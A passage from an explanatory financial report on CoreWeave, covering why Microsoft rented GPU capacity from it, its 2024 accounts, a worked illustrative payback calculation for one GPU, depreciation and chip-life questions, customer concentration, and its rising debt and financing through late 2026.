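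CoreWeave told investors that Microsoft would make up less than half of its future revenue from committed contracts. That calculation included the $15.1 billion outstanding at the end of 2024 and a contract worth up to $11.55 billion that CoreWeave signed with OpenAI in March 2025. Half of the combined total is about $13.3 billion, so the statement could be true even if Microsoft accounted for as much as 88% of the contracts outstanding at the end of 2024.

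Nadella's later remarks support the view that Microsoft rented because it was short of capacity. Asked in December 2024 about the supply of Nvidia chips, he said, "We were definitely constrained in '24," according to an article carried by Longport. He expected supply to improve during 2025. In his interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewers pointed out that Microsoft had announced deals with Nebius, Lambda and Iren within a few weeks. Nadella said that Microsoft would lease buildings, order new ones or rent GPUs as a service wherever it lacked capacity and someone else had it.

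By late 2025 the shortage had moved from chips to buildings with enough electricity. Nadella said Microsoft could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in, Notebookcheck reported. Companies such as CoreWeave could still help because they rented out chips that were already installed and running.

Microsoft's shortage explains why it needed outside suppliers, but not why it gave so much of the work to CoreWeave. Even customers who need computing capacity urgently have minimum requirements. According to a later report by The Next Web, Microsoft considered leasing Oracle's cloud infrastructure but decided against it because of security and compliance concerns.

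### Evidence that separates the explanations

Microsoft's purchases are the clearest evidence that capacity mattered more than service. Microsoft ran one of the world's largest clouds, and within months of the reported deal its virtual machines ran within 2% of Nvidia's bare-metal speed. It had less to gain from CoreWeave's technical help than almost any other customer, yet it bought far more than the others.

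Microsoft's needs explain only part of CoreWeave's growth, because revenue from other customers also rose, from about $149 million in 2023 to $728 million in 2024. Some of these customers may have come because Microsoft did not want their business, whether or not they thought CoreWeave's service was better. On an earnings call in late 2024, Nadella said that Microsoft was not selling raw GPUs for other companies to train models on. "That's a business we turn away," he said, as quoted in Lockwood's *Satya Nadella*. He explained that Microsoft had too much demand for inference and doubted the quality of revenue from start-ups spending venture capital on GPUs.

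The shortage alone does not explain why CoreWeave grew so much more than Lambda and other small clouds that also rented out Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave's early order and heavy borrowing are part of the reason. It had also shown that it could run thousands of H100s as one machine, and very large customers would have wanted some evidence of that before signing. Good service probably helped CoreWeave beat other small clouds to these orders, even if the customers looked beyond the hyperscalers mainly because they needed chips.

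Repeat purchases are harder to interpret. The three large customers that soon signed for more capacity raised their commitments to about four times the original value, so they were presumably satisfied. But customers also return to merely adequate suppliers during a shortage.

OpenAI's decision in early 2025 to buy directly from CoreWeave is somewhat stronger evidence that customers came for the service. In January Microsoft gave OpenAI more freedom to buy computing outside Azure, and by March OpenAI had signed a contract with CoreWeave. If OpenAI had already used CoreWeave's machines through Microsoft, it knew what it was buying. But Fortune notes that the contract also gave OpenAI a sizable stake in CoreWeave, so quality may not have been the only attraction.

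Renewals would be a better test, especially if customers kept paying CoreWeave more than other clouds charged for the same chips. The results for 2023 and 2024 contain little such evidence because most of the large contracts still had years to run.

### Compute providers in AI governance

Some AI policy researchers want companies like CoreWeave to help governments keep track of powerful AI. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that compute providers check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing and report high-risk cases to the government. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI adopted part of this idea, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California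 bill would have required similar checks on customers who rented enough computing to train the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A California law that took effect in January 2026 places its main duties on AI developers instead. Checks on customers can also miss the company training the model. If Microsoft rents a cluster from CoreWeave and lets OpenAI use it, CoreWeave's customer is Microsoft. Competition authorities worry that Nvidia may gain too much influence over the clouds that buy its chips. In June 2024 the French competition authority mentioned Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

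## Whether the growth was financially sound

In its prospectus, CoreWeave argued that its growth was safer than it looked. It generally bought chips only for contracts it had already signed, and the vast majority of its contract revenue came from customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Its contracts averaged about four years, and it expected to recover its equipment spending in about two and a half years on average and to rent the chips out again when those contracts ended.

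Critics doubted that the chips would earn enough to repay what CoreWeave had borrowed. In September 2025 Kerrisdale Capital, an investment firm that had bet on the share price falling, described CoreWeave as a debt-fueled chip-rental business with no lasting advantage over its rivals. That November the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips would stay useful for too long, a complaint that also applies to CoreWeave's accounts. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". Like Kerrisdale, CoreWeave had money at stake, since it wrote its prospectus to sell shares.

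### Why CoreWeave lost $863 million in 2024

CoreWeave's operations made a profit in 2024. The loss came from items further down its accounts.

| 2024 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating income | 324 |
| Revaluation of investors' rights to shares | −756 |
| Net interest | −361 |
| Other income | 48 |
| Income tax | −119 |
| Net loss | −863 |

The revaluation was by far the largest item, and it cost CoreWeave no cash. In earlier financing deals, the company had given some investors the right to obtain shares on terms set in advance. These rights became more valuable as the share price rose, and accounting rules required CoreWeave to record the increase as a loss. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company once the investors took their shares. But a loss on that scale was unlikely to recur, because the main notes behind it turned into shares in the third quarter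 of 2024, and the revaluation in the fourth quarter was only $7 million.

Without the revaluation, CoreWeave would still have lost about $108 million. Interest alone exceeded operating income by $36 million. The gap widened in the fourth quarter, when operating income fell to $113 million and interest rose to $149 million. These figures understate the cost of borrowing because CoreWeave adds some of the interest it pays during construction to the recorded cost of its equipment and expenses it later as depreciation.

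CoreWeave owed income tax despite the loss, partly because it could not deduct the revaluation from its taxable income.

Deloitte approved the 2023 and 2024 accounts, which gave investors some reassurance about these numbers. But CoreWeave disclosed that it had too few qualified accounting staff, weak controls over its financial software and too little separation of financial duties. It described these as material weaknesses, meaning there was a reasonable possibility that a significant error would go unnoticed.

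### One chip over a four-year contract

CoreWeave's payback period is the time it takes to recover the cost of its equipment from adjusted EBITDA, its measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, stock-based pay and certain other items. The company calculates it by subtracting the customer's prepayment from the equipment cost per GPU, then dividing the result by the GPU's annual adjusted EBITDA.

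Suppose a GPU costs $43,000, including its share of the server, network and installation, and rents for $2.25 an hour on a four-year contract. The cost and hourly rate are invented. The prepayment is 15%, the low end of CoreWeave's average range. The margin is 64%, CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA margin in 2024, and the interest rate is 10.53%, the average on its 2024 loan.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
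|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | 8,760 hours × $2.25 | $19,710 |
| Revenue over the contract | 4 × $19,710 | $78,840 |
| Prepayment | 15% of $78,840 | $11,826 |
| Outlay after prepayment | $43,000 − $11,826 | $31,174 |
| Adjusted EBITDA per year | 64% of $19,710 | $12,614 |
| Payback period | $31,174 ÷ $12,614 | about 2.5 years |
| Left after four years, before interest | 4 × $12,614 − $43,000 | about $7,500 |
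| Interest on a loan of $31,174, repaid evenly | 10.53% × half the loan × 4 years | about $6,600 |
| Left after interest | | about $900 |

The example reproduces CoreWeave's payback period of about 2.5 years, yet the contract makes a profit of only $900 on a $43,000 machine. One reason for the difference is that the payback formula leaves out interest, which takes up nearly nine-tenths of what remains after four years. The prepayment also makes the early years look better than the last seven months, when CoreWeave still pays for rent, power and staff but collects nothing.

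The result is very sensitive to the interest rate. At the 14.11% CoreWeave was paying on its 2023 loan, the same contract would lose about $1,300. The real contracts of 2023 probably had higher prices or larger prepayments than this one, because customers were competing for chips.

Revenue from a four-year contract on these terms roughly covers the cost of the chip and the loan, so nearly all of the profit has to come from renting out the chip after the contract ends.

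### How long the chips will earn money

A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, and the part it records each year is called depreciation. CoreWeave depreciated its computing equipment over five years until the end of 2022, and has used six years since then. It justified the change by citing better hardware, software and data center design. The longer period reduced its 2023 expenses by $20 million.

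The choice mattered much more in 2024, when depreciation of servers, networking equipment and related software came to $843 million. The estimates below show what that amount would have been with shorter useful lives. They are approximate because CoreWeave depreciates some of the software over less than six years.

| Assumed life | Depreciation | Operating income |
|---|---|---|
| Six years (as reported) | $843 million | $324 million |
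| Five years | $1,012 million | $156 million |
| Four years | $1,265 million | −$97 million |

If CoreWeave had assumed a four-year life for the chips, it would therefore have reported an operating loss even before paying interest. Changing the estimate changes how much of the chips' cost CoreWeave charges against its early contracts and how much against later ones, but it does not affect how much cash the company has.

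In the example, one-third of the $43,000, or about $14,300, is still on CoreWeave's books when the four-year contract ends. Running the GPU costs about 81 cents an hour. To recover the $14,300 over two more years, CoreWeave would have to rent the GPU out around the clock for about $1.63 an hour, or 72% of the original price. At $1 an hour, it would earn only about $1,700 a year after running costs. Six years is a reasonable estimate of the GPU's useful life only if old chips still work and keep most of their rental value.

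H100 prices in 2024 seemed to support the critics. CoreWeave advertised H100s for more than $4 an hour in 2023, but by late 2024 some smaller clouds were offering them for around $2. Multiyear contracts at fixed prices largely protected CoreWeave's revenue, but a similar fall in three years' time, when those contracts ran out, would hurt it.

Later evidence is more favorable to CoreWeave. On an earnings call in November 2025, Intrator said a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed its contract two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. In August 2026, he said that older chips were renting at prices last seen years before, while prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips were "setting new highs", according to Fortune (2026). CoreWeave had also rented out its A100s again, though its prospectus does not give the prices.

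This is fairly good evidence against a two- or three-year life, but weaker evidence for a six-year one. The H100 did not reach CoreWeave's customers in large numbers until 2023, so even the oldest of these chips were only about three years old in 2026. The Hopper chips CoreWeave installed in 2024 will not enter their fifth year until 2028. The renewals also took place while computing was scarce, and the information about them comes from CoreWeave's chief executive. If supply catches up with demand before 2028, customers may prefer newer, more energy-efficient chips.

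### Fewer doubts about Microsoft, more about OpenAI

Take-or-pay contracts secure revenue only if customers honor them. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave's future revenue depended mainly on Microsoft, which was very unlikely to default but could decide not to renew its contracts.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI in March 2025, worth up to $11.55 billion, was the first big step away from that dependence. As part of the deal, OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave shares without paying cash for them. At the offering price of $40, this was 8.75 million shares, or about 2% of the company. CoreWeave treats the shares as a discount, so it will subtract their value from the revenue it reports under the contract. The discount is about 3% if OpenAI spends the full amount.

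OpenAI later expanded its commitment by $6.5 billion, and Meta signed a six-year agreement worth up to $14.2 billion, according to Parameter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also became a customer.

According to Alpha Spread's (2025) summary of CoreWeave's earnings call, the company's largest customer accounted for 85% of its contracted future revenue at the start of 2025, but by September no customer accounted for more than 35%. The largest customer at the start of the year was almost certainly Microsoft.

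The new contracts reduced CoreWeave's future dependence on Microsoft, but current revenue was slower to change because the chips for the new customers still had to be installed. Microsoft supplied about 70% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025, a higher share than in 2024.

The new customers also brought a risk of nonpayment. Meta was large and very profitable, but OpenAI was losing money and would probably need to keep raising more to pay its bills. OpenAI also had no investment-grade rating. Under CoreWeave's 2024 loan, borrowing for a customer without one cost about 17.5% a year, including the benchmark and the margin. At that rate, the example contract would lose about $3,500.

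In July 2025 CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan for its OpenAI contract at 4 percentage points over the benchmark rate, a smaller margin than it had paid a year earlier on loans for contracts with its best customers. This suggests that lenders who had studied the OpenAI contract thought a default much less likely than the 2024 terms implied, though it does not prove that OpenAI will pay for the whole term.

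### What the 2025 share offering paid for

CoreWeave ended 2024 with $7.9 billion of debt. About $2.5 billion was due within a year, and the company had only $1.4 billion of freely available cash. It also expected payments from customers and could borrow more under its existing loans, but it needed more money from investors to keep expanding.

CoreWeave sold shares to the public in March 2025 at $40 each, 15% less than investors had paid in the private sale of October 2024. The offering raised about $1.42 billion after underwriters' fees. CoreWeave planned to use roughly $1 billion to repay a loan due that December and to set aside another $500 million as security for its 2024 loan. This made its existing debt safer, but the two uses added up to slightly more than the proceeds, so the company would still have to finance new chips mostly by borrowing.

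### Interest and debt by late 2026

CoreWeave's revenue continued to grow very quickly, and its interest costs grew faster. The table compares the third quarters of three successive years.

| Third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $584 million | $1.37 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $117 million | $52 million | $207 million |
| Net interest | $104 million | $311 million | $846 million |
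| Net loss | $360 million | $110 million | $709 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 18% | 23% | 23% |

The 2024 loss is a poor basis for comparison because it included a $341 million revaluation. Comparing operating income with interest is more informative. In the third quarter of 2024, operating income just covered interest. Two years later, it covered about a quarter of it. The second quarter of 2026 was worse. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reports an operating loss of $49 million and net interest of $640 million.

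CoreWeave still had enough cash coming in to pay its interest, because depreciation reduces operating income without using cash. Its results for the third quarter of 2025 show adjusted EBITDA of $838 million, or 2.7 times its net interest, down from 3.6 times a year earlier. But adjusted EBITDA does not account for the money the company needs to repay its loans and eventually replace its chips.

Some of the losses are a normal result of fast growth, because the faster CoreWeave expands, the more costs it carries without matching revenue. This can go wrong, as it did in late 2025, when one data center built by another company was late and CoreWeave cut its planned capital spending for the year by about 40%, to between $12 billion and $14 billion. Most of the spending it cut moved into early 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that the finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said capital spending in 2026 would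 be "well in excess of double that of 2025". By November 2026, CoreWeave's planned capital spending for the year was $37 billion to $39 billion, nearly three times its expected revenue.

CoreWeave's debt had reached about $46.9 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Dina, almost six times its level at the end of 2024. Quarterly revenue grew a little less than fivefold between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. The company therefore had more debt for each dollar of revenue than when it went public, although some of the debt had paid for equipment that was not yet producing revenue.

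The backlog of contracted revenue grew even faster, from $104 billion in June 2026 to $132.5 billion in September. Allowing for what it delivered during the quarter, CoreWeave must have added roughly $32 billion in new contracted revenue. The backlog is somewhat broader than the $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations at the end of 2024, because it also includes other revenue that CoreWeave expects to earn under its contracts. It is strong evidence of demand but much weaker evidence that the contracts will be profitable, because CoreWeave still has to buy many of the chips, find buildings for them and borrow at a low enough rate to make a profit.

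### The share fall of October 2026

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026 as investors worried about a possible AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, links the fall to rising interest rates and growing distrust of indebted AI cloud companies. The yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 16%. Higher yields indicate that the company would have to pay more interest on new bonds, though they do not change the interest on bonds it has already sold.

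CoreWeave addressed the concern about demand on November 10, when it reported third-quarter revenue above analysts' expectations and raised its forecast for the year to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion. The shares rose several percent in late trading, recovering only a small part of the loss.

CoreWeave also changed how it planned to finance its growth. Agrawal said that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts, so their repayment depends on CoreWeave as a whole. Intrator told analysts that most of the capital for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and suppliers such as Nvidia. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. It had also raised about $4.2 billion from notes that investors can convert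 into shares, and had arranged to sell up to 35 million new shares.

This plan reduces the need for expensive debt, but it has drawbacks. Prepayments leave less cash to collect at the end of each contract, as in the example, and new shares dilute existing owners. The plan also makes CoreWeave more dependent on its largest customers and on Nvidia, whose willingness to help may fall along with demand for chips.

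Meanwhile, CoreWeave was preparing a new loan, secured by customer contracts, that it expected to be rated investment grade. Early discussions suggested a yield of 7% to 7.5%, less than half the yield on its worst-performing bonds. As in 2024, lenders trusted CoreWeave's customers more than CoreWeave itself, and the difference in rates could determine whether new contracts make money. After interest, CoreWeave would keep about $2,800 from the example contract if it borrowed at 7.5%, but would lose about $2,500 if it borrowed at 16%.
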